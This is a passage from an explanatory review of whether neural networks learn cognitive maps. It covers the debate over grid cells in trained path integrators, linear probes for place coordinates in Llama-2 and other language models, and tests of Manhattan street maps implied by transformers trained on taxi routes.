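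This is zero at k = 0, peaks at about k = 0.96 and then declines. A wave at the peak repeats about every 6.5 units (2π/0.96). The target therefore favours stripes with that spacing, equally in every direction.

The penalty on negative firing breaks the tie between wave directions. Adding two equal waves at right angles gives a square lattice with peaks of height 2 and troughs of depth 2. Adding three equal waves at 60 degrees, with their crests aligned, gives a hexagonal lattice with peaks of height 3 and troughs of depth only 1.5. Shallower troughs incur less of the penalty, and Sorscher and colleagues proved that their penalty favours these triplets of waves.

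Their simulations fit the theory. They trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM network like that of Banino and colleagues, and a feedforward network, which has no memory from one step to the next. With broad bumps and no surround, all three developed square lattices. Adding a surround made the patterns irregular. Combining the surround with a requirement that activity (or, in the feedforward network, weights) be non-negative made them hexagonal. This could explain the earlier mix of results. One problem is that the feedforward network also develops hexagons, even though it receives no information about movement and does no path integration.

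### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often path integration leads to grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in an arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the architecture, the training algorithm, the rule that converts a unit's input into activity, and the format in which the network reported its position. The formats included x and y coordinates, distance and angle, plain bumps, and bumps with a surround. A network passed if its position error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

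Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had a grid-like unit, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). This count favors the grid cell claim because a network needed only one such unit to qualify, a triangular blob that doesn't repeat can also get a high grid score, and the researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. I would not read much into the exact figure, because it depends on which settings the researchers tested.

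Networks trained to output their position as coordinates, as a distance and angle, or as plain bumps of activity learned to path-integrate without developing grid cells. Grid cells appeared only when the target bumps had a surround.

Even then, the details of the surround mattered. The earlier papers described two Gaussians of equal height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a "difference of softmaxes", which scales each bump so that its values across all the place cells add up to one. In the example above, equal heights would let the wide Gaussian outweigh the narrow one, and the strongest wave would again be infinitely long. Networks trained with equal heights did not develop grids. The researchers then trained 1,086 networks on Gaussians chosen to resemble the softmax version closely. Only one had better grid scores than the softmax networks, and two others identical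 to it except for their random starting point scored poorly.

The target also determined the spacing of the lattice, since wider bumps gave wider grids. A rat has several modules of grid cells, each with a spacing roughly 1.4 times that of the next smaller one, but almost all the networks developed a single module. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the simulated place cells more realistic, with an average of about four firing locations each and a range of sizes, the networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared.

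Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told the McGovern Institute that reproducing a known result is weak evidence when a network has so many adjustable parameters. A prediction that experimenters later confirm would be much stronger. By that standard the hexagons are weak evidence, because everyone building these networks already knew about grid cells.

### The reply, and the answers to it

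Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues responded in 2023 with *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. By their account, Sorscher and colleagues took the criticism to be about undisclosed fine-tuning, and answered that their own theory already covered the results of the sweep. They also argued that grids survive changes in the width of the target, and that even plain bumps can produce lattices under the right settings.

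Schaeffer and colleagues note that the reply covered only widths of 11 to 13 centimetres, while their own sweep ran from 8 to 20. They repeated the sweep with networks of 4,096 units, the size used in the reply, and the grids were again sensitive to width. The new code for plain bumps produced square lattices, in a more complicated network whose training randomly switched off half the units in one layer at a time. With less of this random switching, or a different learning rate or training algorithm, the lattices vanished, though the network still path-integrated well. Non-negative firing raised the scores for hexagonal patterns, as the theory predicts, but it raised the scores for square patterns more.

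Their most important objection is that the theory isn't about path integration. The expression that g minimises doesn't include movement and only describes how to reproduce a given set of place cells. The objection seems right, and the hexagons in the feedforward network support it.

The charge that Sorscher and colleagues obscured the role of the target is only partly fair. In the highlights of their 2023 paper they mention only non-negative firing, but in a short summary on the same page they describe centre-surround outputs as essential too. Sensitivity to settings does not refute the theory either, since the brain could use the settings that work, as Dorrell and Whittington point out. The choice of target is harder to defend, because recordings of place cells do not show the required surround and plain Gaussians fit the recordings better.

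Sorscher and colleagues also defended their networks by arguing that they resemble real brains. They used the firing patterns of model units to predict those of 778 neurons from the rat entorhinal cortex, and the predictions were almost as good as those based on another animal's neurons. But random patterns that shared only the average and the correlations of the real ones gave predictions that were just as good. The network of Banino and colleagues did about equally well, despite its unconvincing grids. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this kind of test favours any network whose activity varies in many independent ways, because the fitting procedure then has more patterns to combine. We therefore can't tell from a good fit which network uses the brain's code, for much the same reason that a good probe score needs an untrained control.

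### Why shifted copies make path integration easy

If path integration alone doesn't produce grid cells in networks, why do rats have them? Dorrell and Whittington explain the advantage of grid cells by comparing ways of assigning cells to places. A simple example is an animal that moves one position at a time along a corridor with 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59.

With place cells that each fire at one position, updating the position is trivial. If cell 17 is active and the animal steps right, cell 18 should fire next. But each position needs its own cell, so 12 cells can't cover 60 positions.

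A network can represent more positions with the same number of cells if each cell fires at several positions, because the combination of active cells identifies the position. Twelve cells that are either on or off have 4,096 possible combinations. But if each cell's firing positions are irregular, knowing that one cell is active and that the animal stepped right isn't enough to work out which cells will be active next, so the network has to learn a separate update for each combination it uses.

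Grid cells avoid this. The 12 cells can be divided into modules of 3, 4 and 5, with the cells in each module numbered from 0. In the module of 3, cell 0 fires at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, cell 1 fires at 1, 4, 7 and so on, and cell 2 fires at the rest. The cells have the same pattern, each shifted by one position from the last, and the other modules work the same way. At position 17 the active cells are 2, 1 and 2. When the animal steps right, every module moves on by one cell, returning to 0 after its last cell, so the active cells become 0, 2 and 3, which is the combination for position 18. Because no two of 3, 4 and 5 share a factor greater than 1, all 60 positions have different combinations. The 12 cells can therefore distinguish as many positions as 60 cells that each fire at only one, with the same simple update everywhere.

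Because of this regularity, no cell in the module of 3 can distinguish position 2 from position 5, so the other modules have to. A code meant only to identify positions would work better if its cells differed in which positions they failed to distinguish. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are the most efficient code for position among those that also make path integration easy, though not the most efficient overall.

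They tested this by calculating the best code under different requirements. With plenty of neurons, ordinary place cells were always the best code. With few neurons, the best code depended on whether it had to support path integration and on how the objective rewarded telling positions apart. A "linear" objective keeps rewarding the code for separating positions that are already easy to distinguish, while a "nonlinear" one mainly rewards separating positions that are still easy to confuse.

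| With few neurons | Linear objective | Nonlinear objective |
|---|---|---|
| Path integration not required | Place cells | Cells with several irregular firing locations |
| Path integration required | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

Only the last combination gives the arrangement found in rats. The place-cell targets that produced grids in the sweep's networks belong in the linear column, which may explain why those networks rarely developed more than one module.

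### Where the two sides have converged

In their January 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington argue that, despite the dispute, the field largely agrees that grid cells arise when a network has to encode position accurately, path-integrate, and obey biological constraints, mainly that firing is low and never negative. Modellers have expressed these requirements mathematically in different ways and still obtained grids.

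One alternative to the surround is to preserve distances. In these models, which researchers call conformal, a small movement Δx must satisfy

‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ = s‖Δx‖

where s is a constant. A step of a given length then changes the internal state by the same amount wherever the animal is and whichever way it goes. In *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022), Xu and colleagues obtained hexagonal grids this way, in a model that tracked position almost exactly for 30 steps. Trained on plain bumps without the distance requirement, their networks developed no lattice, as Schaeffer and colleagues report.

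A requirement to preserve distances is easier to justify than the surround, because it gives every part of the arena the same resolution. But it is still a designer's choice. Dorrell and Whittington show that, like the surround, it favours one spatial frequency, which depends on the distance over which the designer applies the requirement.

In these models, preserving distances under limits on firing is enough to produce hexagons, even without path integration, but the lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, making them shifted copies of one another. The same happens with the surround. Path integration therefore seems to explain the alignment of grid cells, which is an important feature, but not their hexagonal pattern.

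The critics have ended up close to this position. Schaeffer and colleagues later trained a network of their own without place-cell targets. It had to path-integrate and keep its internal states for different places well apart, and it developed several modules of grid cells. The remaining dispute is mostly about how to describe such results. A network that must path-integrate and also meet several carefully chosen requirements on its code is very different from the "generic network" of 2018.

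The agreement may also be less complete than the review suggests. Dorrell and Whittington count only two models that produce several modules without having them built in, their own and another that uses an objective they proposed. They also acknowledge that it is unclear exactly which constraints are necessary. In *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues trained a network to path-integrate while keeping its position decodable, and it developed place-like and wall-tuned units but no grid cells. Perhaps it had enough units for place cells to be the better solution, as in Dorrell and Whittington's calculations.

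### Networks that manage without their grid cells

Standard recurrent networks that develop grid cells may not use them for path integration. Dorrell and Whittington cite two studies in which band-like units, which fire in parallel stripes, appeared to do the integrating. The networks could still path-integrate without their grid cells.

The proposed explanation is that the network splits the two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones. One group of band-like units tracks progress in one direction, and another group tracks it in a second direction. As the animal moves, activity travels through each group as if around a ring. Combining the bands then produces the grid cells, because the training target rewards hexagonal patterns. On this account, the grid cells result from path integration but don't perform it.

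The evidence is mixed, however. In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, Chu and colleagues cut connections between groups of units to trace the flow of information. They found that velocity information reaches the band cells first, but that band and grid cells then carry out path integration together. When Sorscher and colleagues removed the units with the highest grid scores from their network, its position estimates became much worse, while removing the units with the lowest scores made little difference.

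Sorscher and colleagues measured the damage at the place-cell output, so removing grid cells might have harmed the network's ability to report its position more than its ability to track it. That wouldn't explain why removing low-scoring units was harmless, since any band-like units should have been among them. A clearer test would be to silence the band-like and grid-like units separately in the same network, retraining the output layer each time before measuring the error.

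Rats seem to path-integrate differently. Their entorhinal cortex contains cells that fire in a grid pattern, but only when the animal faces a particular direction. In the leading model of the circuit, these cells excite grid cells whose patterns are shifted in that direction, which moves the activity along as the animal walks. Estimates of the connections between real cells match this arrangement. Dorrell and Whittington report that no trained network has been shown to path-integrate this way, so even a network with convincing hexagonal firing patterns may not work like the brain.

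### A map and one particular code for it

The sweep undermines the claim that path integration by itself leads to grid cells, but not the claim that networks learn to keep track of where they are. Nearly 90% of them did, with or without a lattice. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar distinction. Any network that finds ripe apples in photographs will probably develop some representation of round red objects, because it needs one. But that representation can be spread over individual units in many ways, and the task alone doesn't determine which one the network uses.

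This criticism therefore doesn't directly affect the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues, since nobody claimed that they had grid cells. The evidence for their map is what a decoder or a second agent could do with their memory, regardless of how that memory encoded space. But researchers could still apply the sceptics' method by training many such agents with different position sensors, rewards and types of memory, and counting how often a floor plan can be decoded. If it could be decoded under most of these variations, it would be reasonable to attribute the map to the task.

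Grid cells alone are not a map, because they can supply only coordinates. A language model without grid-like units could therefore still have a map, and the grid-like units that researchers have reported in some transformers are not enough to show that those models have one.

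## The view that language models learn maps of the real world from text

Any map in a language model must come from what people write. People tend to mention a place along with others near it. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) give the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but often appear together because a bridge joins them. Other towns are mentioned together because they share a municipality, a natural disaster or a development project. They conjectured that a model trained on many thousands of such mentions might develop a fairly detailed map. The models they tested were small, and predicted the coordinates of cities no better than a much simpler method that only records which words appear near each other.

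### Reading coordinates from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried this with Meta's much larger Llama-2 models. They compiled three lists, one of 39,585 places around the world, one of 29,997 in the United States and one of 19,838 in New York City. The world list includes cities, lakes and buildings, but only those whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, so the models had probably read about them. The New York list includes individual schools, churches and bridges.

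They gave a model each name and recorded the hidden state at the name's last token, in every layer. They then fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. In the largest model each hidden state has 8,192 numbers, so an ordinary linear fit could easily pick up chance patterns. Ridge regression reduces this risk by choosing the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A contains the hidden states, with one row per place, and Y contains the true coordinates. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The scores below are R² values for places the researchers left out of the fit.

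| Llama-2 model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

The map is good at the scale of continents and poor at the scale of a city. The probe's R² for New York is 0.359, which means its typical error is still 80% of what it would be if it always guessed the middle of the city. Gurnee and Tegmark expected this because most of the places on the New York list are obscure. They also point out that the largest model improved most over the smaller ones on New York, so even larger models might learn detailed maps of individual cities.

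Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so the probe wasn't just inferring the location from the spelling of the last token. A more flexible, nonlinear probe scored only slightly higher on the world list, at 0.926. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that the model retrieves a location whenever it processes a place name. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score.

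### Coordinates or country labels

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise the main objection, which is that the geography could be in the probe and not in the model. Suppose the hidden state for Lyon contains a marker for "in France" but nothing more about Lyon's location. A linear probe could give that marker a weight equal to the coordinates of the middle of France, and do the same for every other country. It would then place each town at the centre of its country, and the result would look like a world map.

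Such a probe would score very well. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated that knowing only each place's country and the average position of places in that country would give an R² of about 0.96 on the same world list. That is higher than the 0.911 for the largest Llama-2 model, so a high R² on this list can't answer the objection.

To test whether the probe had learned a separate weight for each country, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of its training. If it had, it would have no useful weight for the missing country. They measured the result with proximity error. For each place, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position. A perfect probe scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5.

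For the largest model, the error averaged 0.071 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it had not. Leaving out whole American states had a smaller effect, raising the error from 0.121 to 0.188. Leaving out whole boroughs of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance. The probe tended to place countries left out of its training data in the right direction but at the wrong position.

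An error of 0.164 is much better than chance, so unrelated country markers can't fully explain it. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for real coordinates, because the model might also have markers for regions that cross borders. A marker for "Scandinavia", for example, would put Sweden near Norway even if the probe's training data included no Swedish towns.

Barenholtz ran harder tests on the smallest Llama-2 model and found weaker evidence of a map. When each continent in turn was left out of the probe's training, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, so the probe did worse than always guessing the average. When the missing continent was the Americas, the median error in longitude was about 152 degrees, nearly halfway around the world. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The probe's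 placement of towns within a country was so noisy that moving every predicted position to the average prediction for its country improved the scores, from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

Another of Barenholtz's results gives the map view more support. Barenholtz removed from the hidden states everything that a linear model could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. Its R² was close to zero, as expected, because nearly all the variation in position on this list is between countries. But within countries, its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The hidden states evidently contain more than country markers, though the finer information could be markers for provinces and regions instead of coordinates.

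So the country objection seems to explain most of the R², but not all of it. Scores on the United States list are more informative than scores on the world list because every place on the US list is in the same country. Knowing which state a place is in could raise scores in the same way, but they fell relatively little in the test that left out whole states.

### Newer models

In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same world list but predicting positions on a three-dimensional globe. The average error, measured straight through the Earth, was 535 miles (about 860 kilometres). Excluding about 7,000 places whose country the model couldn't name made the task easier.

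Evidence on larger recent models mostly comes from their answers, since companies don't usually give outsiders access to the models' hidden states. *GPSBench* (2026) tested how well 14 models match coordinates to places. GPT-5.1 got the country right 81.1% of the time, the province 61.2% and the city 12.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 96.5%, 72.9% and 23.0%. Adding noise to the coordinates made relatively little difference, which suggests that the models had not memorised particular strings of digits. The pattern resembles the probe results, with good knowledge of countries and poor knowledge of anything smaller. But the task also requires the model to interpret coordinates, so a person who could draw a good map of Europe from memory might do badly on it.

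*How does a blind model see the earth*, a blog post from August 2025, describes a simpler test. The writer gave models the coordinates of each point on a grid covering the globe and asked whether it was land or water. Together, the answers form a map. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, answered "land" everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, the map showed rough versions of the Americas and Oceania separate from Eurasia, and larger models produced recognisable coastlines. The mid-sized models produced smooth blobs of land, whereas a model that had only memorised the coordinates of towns should have produced scattered dots. But as some readers objected, the training text contains huge numbers of coordinates, so a model might get many points right by guessing from the nearest ones it has read.

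*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It examined the hidden states of GPT-OSS, Qwen and Gemma models as they processed descriptions of locations. When the researchers grouped similar hidden states and plotted the groups on a map of Los Angeles, the pattern looked almost random. Models with extra training on locations had better organised hidden states, and probes could predict coordinates from them more accurately. The result fits Gurnee and Tegmark's weak result for New York, but it isn't a failed replication of their work, because the inputs were descriptions and not well-known names. It would be more informative to take one of the large open models now available and repeat the test that leaves out whole countries.

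### How word statistics produce a map

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why word embeddings learned from text would contain coordinates that a linear probe can read. Word embeddings are much simpler than language models. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, based only on which other words appear near it. It can't process a sentence, and "May" has the same vector whether it means the month or the verb.

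The starting point is a table with an entry for every pair of words:

M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is how often words i and j appear near each other, and P_i P_j is how often they would by chance. The entry is zero when the two are equal and positive when P_ij is larger. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that embeddings learn the leading components of this table, the patterns across words that account for most of it.

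Karkada and colleagues then assume translation symmetry, meaning that the entry for two places depends only on how far apart they are. For example, four towns might lie on a straight road running north to south, with the entry halving for each step between them.

| | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Town 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Town 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Town 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
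| Town 4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

A component is a pattern that keeps its shape when multiplied by the table. The pattern (2, 1, −1, −2) is an example. Town 1 gives 1×2 + 1/2×1 − 1/4×1 − 1/8×2 = 2, and town 2 gives 1/2×2 + 1×1 − 1/2×1 − 1/4×2 = 1. By symmetry, towns 3 and 4 give −1 and −2, so the pattern is unchanged and its strength is 1.

We also need to centre the table by subtracting averages, so that only the differences between towns remain. Centring doesn't change (2, 1, −1, −2), because its values already add up to zero. The other components of the centred table are (1, −1, −1, 1), with strength 0.5625, and (1, −2, 2, −1), with strength 0.375. The leading component therefore has the towns in their order along the road, although the table contains only pairwise statistics.

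The middle gap is twice as wide as the others, but a linear probe can correct this by mixing components. Adding 1.4 times (2, 1, −1, −2) to 0.2 times (1, −2, 2, −1) gives (3, 1, −1, −3), which is evenly spaced. Gurnee and Tegmark saw something similar in Llama-2. When they gave the probe only the leading components of the hidden states, it needed far fewer of them to put places in roughly the right order than to predict their coordinates accurately.

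Karkada and colleagues prove more general versions of this. The leading components vary slowly across the map, and later ones vary faster. A linear probe can approximate a coordinate by adding components together, and it gets more accurate as it receives more of them. They tested this prediction about accuracy on years, not places. For places, they calculated the components that the 48 contiguous US states would have if co-occurrence depended only on the distance between the states' centres. The components of word embeddings and of a language model's hidden states looked much the same as the calculated ones.

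The table gives the order of the towns but not which end of the road is north, because the pattern (−2, −1, 1, 2) fits it just as well. The probe learns the direction from the true coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected from their missing countries that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into ours. If we fit a probe to the first three towns using only the leading component, it correctly places the fourth town beyond the third, but at about −2.4 instead of −3.

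This makes Barenholtz's result for continents weaker evidence against a world map than it seems. If the model stores positions as waves, a linear rule that works for Europe, Africa and Asia may fail badly in the Americas even though the model's map includes them. But the rule would also fail if the model had only unconnected regional maps. One could distinguish these possibilities by giving the probe the locations of a few dozen places on the missing continent and testing whether it then locates the rest correctly.

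### Deleting the sentences that mention both places

A model might only have memorised which places people mention together. Karkada and colleagues tested a version of this idea on the months of the year, which form a circle in embeddings. They took the table for 25,000 words from English Wikipedia and removed every entry that pairs one month with another. The resulting embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order, leaving out the ambiguous "May".

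This works because many other words also depend on the season. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". December and January have similar relationships with thousands of such words, so they get similar vectors even if they never appear together. Pairs of months account for only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. The effect of deleting those entries is fixed, while the seasonal pattern gets stronger in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so with enough of these words the leading components hardly change.

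The same should apply to our four towns. If we delete every sentence that mentions two of them, the remaining text still links towns 1 and 2 to the same river and regional newspaper, and town 4 has less in common with them. Karkada and colleagues argue that geography works this way, but they did the deletion experiment only on months. It would be worth repeating for a few hundred cities, because it bears on one of the main reasons for wanting a map. A model that can place two towns relative to each other when no text mentions both has gone beyond a list of facts, much as a walker with a graph can plan a trip they have never made.

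### How much of the map simple statistics can explain

Barenholtz tested how well word embeddings predict the locations of places on Gurnee and Tegmark's world list. Averaging the vectors of the words in each place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.87 for the smallest Llama-2 model. Part of the gap arises because names can be ambiguous. When Barenholtz used embeddings that have a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, and so distinguish between places with the same name, R² rose to 0.79.

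Language models locate places much more precisely than article embeddings do. On places that have an article embedding, Llama-2's median error was 758 kilometres, compared with 2,448 kilometres for the embeddings. A typical error of 2,400 kilometres is too large to distinguish Spain from Poland. Karkada and colleagues' theory doesn't fully explain the language models' added precision because it covers only embeddings. Still, most of the information the probe uses seems to overlap with simple word statistics. When Barenholtz removed the part of Llama-2's hidden states that word embeddings could predict, R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

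Some of these statistics have little to do with location. Barenholtz found that in one set of embeddings, places further east were more similar to British spellings such as "organising", and places further west to the names of American universities. *Language statistics shape spatial processing* reports that across more than 40,000 cities in five European countries, the letters in a city's name carry information about its location. A probe can use such clues whether or not the model has anything like a map, so a fair test should subtract the accuracy that can be reached from embeddings and spelling alone.

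### Whether the models use these coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons in Llama-2 whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They found several "space neurons" whose activity varies with the location of cities, landmarks and other places. Nobody had trained these neurons to do this, so Gurnee and Tegmark consider them very strong evidence that the model has learned and uses spatial features.

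To check, they held one neuron's activity at zero in the smallest model and looked for the words in Wikipedia articles that became hardest to predict. For one space neuron, the words were mostly in descriptions of climate, such as the code for a tropical savanna. For another, the words included "Europe" in phrases like "one of the oldest cities in". The neurons therefore contribute to predictions that depend on location. But a neuron that only marks large regions, such as the tropics or Europe, could have the same effects.

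A more convincing test would be to set a space neuron to different values and check whether the locations in the model's answers change. Gurnee and Tegmark did this only with a time neuron. Changing its value changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book came out.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered the representation of location in GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, as it completed sentences saying which country a city is in. Partway through the network, they changed the city's hidden state in 80 small steps to move the probe's estimate of the city's position either closer to the truth or further away. Moving it further away cut the model's accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Moving it closer raised accuracy by only 0.18 points, which they suggest is because the model was already near the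 best it could do.

The large drop is hard to interpret. Moving eighty steps away from the truth may make a hidden state too unusual for later layers to use, in which case the model would fail at any question about the city. Random changes of the same size would be a useful comparison. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues had a separate classifier guess the country from the model's last layer, and found that random noise had no effect. That makes general damage less likely, but they didn't report the same check for the model's own answers.

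In the classifier experiment, they also edited the hidden state for Tokyo so that the probe would output the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not enough to change its answer. General damage to the hidden state wouldn't produce such a specific shift. But the country objection applies here too. If the probe gets its coordinates from country markers, then moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires on the probe's map means weakening the marker for Japan and strengthening the one for Argentina.

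An edit within one country would avoid this. Researchers could alter the hidden state for Marseille so that the probe reads the position of Lille, then ask the model whether Marseille is north of Paris and how far it is from Brussels. If the model gave the right answers for Lille and still gave France as the country, that would be strong evidence that it uses something like coordinates.

### What text has in common with people's mental maps

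People also learn geography partly from language. In *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022) used word embeddings in eight languages to estimate the locations of 25 European capitals. They estimated latitude by comparing how similar each name's vector is to the vectors for "north" and "south", and longitude by doing the same with "east" and "west". True latitude explained about 24% of the variation in the estimated latitudes, and true longitude explained about 10% of the variation in the estimated longitudes. These maps are weak, but the method never uses true coordinates to make its estimates, so the information about direction must come from the text.

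In one experiment, 43 Italian students judged which of two Italian cities is further north. The students answered faster when the cities were further apart, and distance in the text-based map predicted their speed slightly better than true distance did. True distance better predicted whether they answered correctly. In another experiment, 41 students saw a dot on a map of Italy and chose which of two cities it marked. The pattern was the same, but the text-based map's advantage in predicting speed was barely statistically significant.

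Gatti and colleagues conclude that text reproduces the distortions in people's mental maps, and that such maps don't require a dedicated spatial system in the brain. The first claim is plausible but rests on response times, which only indirectly reflect where people think cities are. Asking people to mark cities on a blank map, which they suggest as a next step, would test it better. The second claim is too strong, because the distortions in the text could come from the mental maps of the people who wrote it, even if everyone had learned geography from atlases and travel.

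The same group has since used text to recover the layout of underground networks in five European cities (Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *A map of words*). The method also works for fictional places. Gatti and colleagues cite a 2012 study that reconstructed the layout of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. A language model's map may likewise be closer to how people write about the world than to the world itself. Researchers could check this by comparing a probe's errors with people's errors for the same cities.

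### Two readings of the same statistics

On one reading, these statistics explain how a language model learns a real map. Places appear together in text because they are near each other, and a model that compresses enough text recovers their layout. On this reading, the result is still a map even if we can explain how the model learned it. Karkada and colleagues also point to cases where language models calculate with similar geometry, for example to work out which month comes five months after November.

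On the other reading, the statistics show that decoding a map from a language model is weak evidence that it has an internal model of the world. A map can also be decoded from word embeddings, which can't plan or reason. Barenholtz claims only that decoding coordinates can't distinguish an internal model of the world from associations between words, not that language models lack such a model.

Both readings can be right, because the first is about where the coordinates come from and the second is about what their presence shows. A paper atlas can't plan a trip, but a person can use it to plan one. Similarly, a language model has a cognitive map in the sense used here only if the rest of the network can use the stored positions to work out relations it hasn't read about. The experiments on space neurons and on Tokyo are a start, but they don't yet show this.

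A traveller also needs to know how places are connected, which coordinates alone do not show. The straight-line distance between Copenhagen and Malmö was the same before the bridge opened, when the only way across was by boat. A model that had not learned what connects the two cities could place both perfectly and still give impossible directions between them.

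## The view that language models find their way without a coherent map

Some researchers argue that language models can give good directions without a coherent map, and that their mistakes show this. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for this view in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. For a city, the "world model" is the street map.

### Learning Manhattan from taxi directions

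Vafa and colleagues generated routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions such as "north" or "south-west", and an end marker. They then trained transformers from scratch to predict the next token in these sequences, without giving them a map or any coordinates.

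Some models trained only on shortest routes. Others trained on perturbed routes, which are the shortest routes after street lengths are randomly changed to imitate traffic. A third group trained on random walks, in which the taxi wanders instead of heading for its destination.

On trips that were not in the training data, each model gave valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

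Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves prove little, and illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a player who picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

### Two tests on six street corners

Their own tests evaluate whole continuations instead of single moves. Suppose a town has six street corners. Corners 1, 2 and 3 run from west to east along the southern street, and corners 4, 5 and 6 lie directly north of them. The streets are one-way, and cars can only drive east or north.

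From corner 1, the routes "east, north" and "north, east" both end at corner 5, where the only way on is east to corner 6. A model with a coherent map should therefore allow the same continuations after both routes. If it allows "east" after one but not the other, it is treating one corner as two places. Vafa and colleagues call this the sequence compression test.

The other test, sequence distinction, checks whether the model distinguishes between corners. The route "north" ends at corner 4, and "north, east" ends at corner 5. The only legal next turn at both corners is east, so a test of the next turn can't distinguish them. But a car can go east twice from corner 4 and only once from corner 5, so a coherent model should allow "east, east" only after the first route. Recall is the share of these distinguishing continuations that the model gets right. Precision is the share of the differences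 in the model's answers that match real differences between the corners.

For Manhattan, the researchers compared pairs of routes that reached the same corner and had the same destination. They sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route, and the pair failed if the model gave any turn in them a probability below 1% after the other route. The rule is strict, but the scores changed little with the number of continuations sampled, so rare mistakes are probably not the main reason for the failures.

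| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Perturbed | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The true street map would score 1 on every measure, and an untrained transformer scored 0 on the last three. The random-walk model distinguished corners almost perfectly, but half the time it treated the same corner differently depending on how the taxi had got there. When the researchers compared only the next turn, its compression score was perfect, so the inconsistencies appear only further along the route.

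The random-walk model was also trained on much more data, 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million for the shortest-route model. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the perturbed-route model was trained on 1.7 billion tokens and was as large as the random-walk model, yet had the worst compression score of the three.

### Drawing the streets that the answers imply

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's directions imply. They kept all the intersections in their true positions and collected each model's routes for 6,400 random trips. Their method drew the real streets wherever a route was possible on the real map. It added a false street only when the model made a turn that doesn't exist, and it chose the street that best fit the turns that followed.

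Even for the random-walk model, the resulting map looks little like Manhattan. Some streets are labelled north-west but run east, and others would have to be flyovers crossing several blocks. About 20% of the model's routes on these trips were invalid, so the researchers checked whether occasional errors could explain the map's distortions. They took correct routes, added random errors at the same rate and drew a new map from them. This map was much closer to the real one.

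This control rules out isolated random errors, but the model could make several wrong turns in a row if it mistakes one corner for another and carries on from there. Those errors would distort the drawing more than scattered ones would.

### Forcing the taxi off its route

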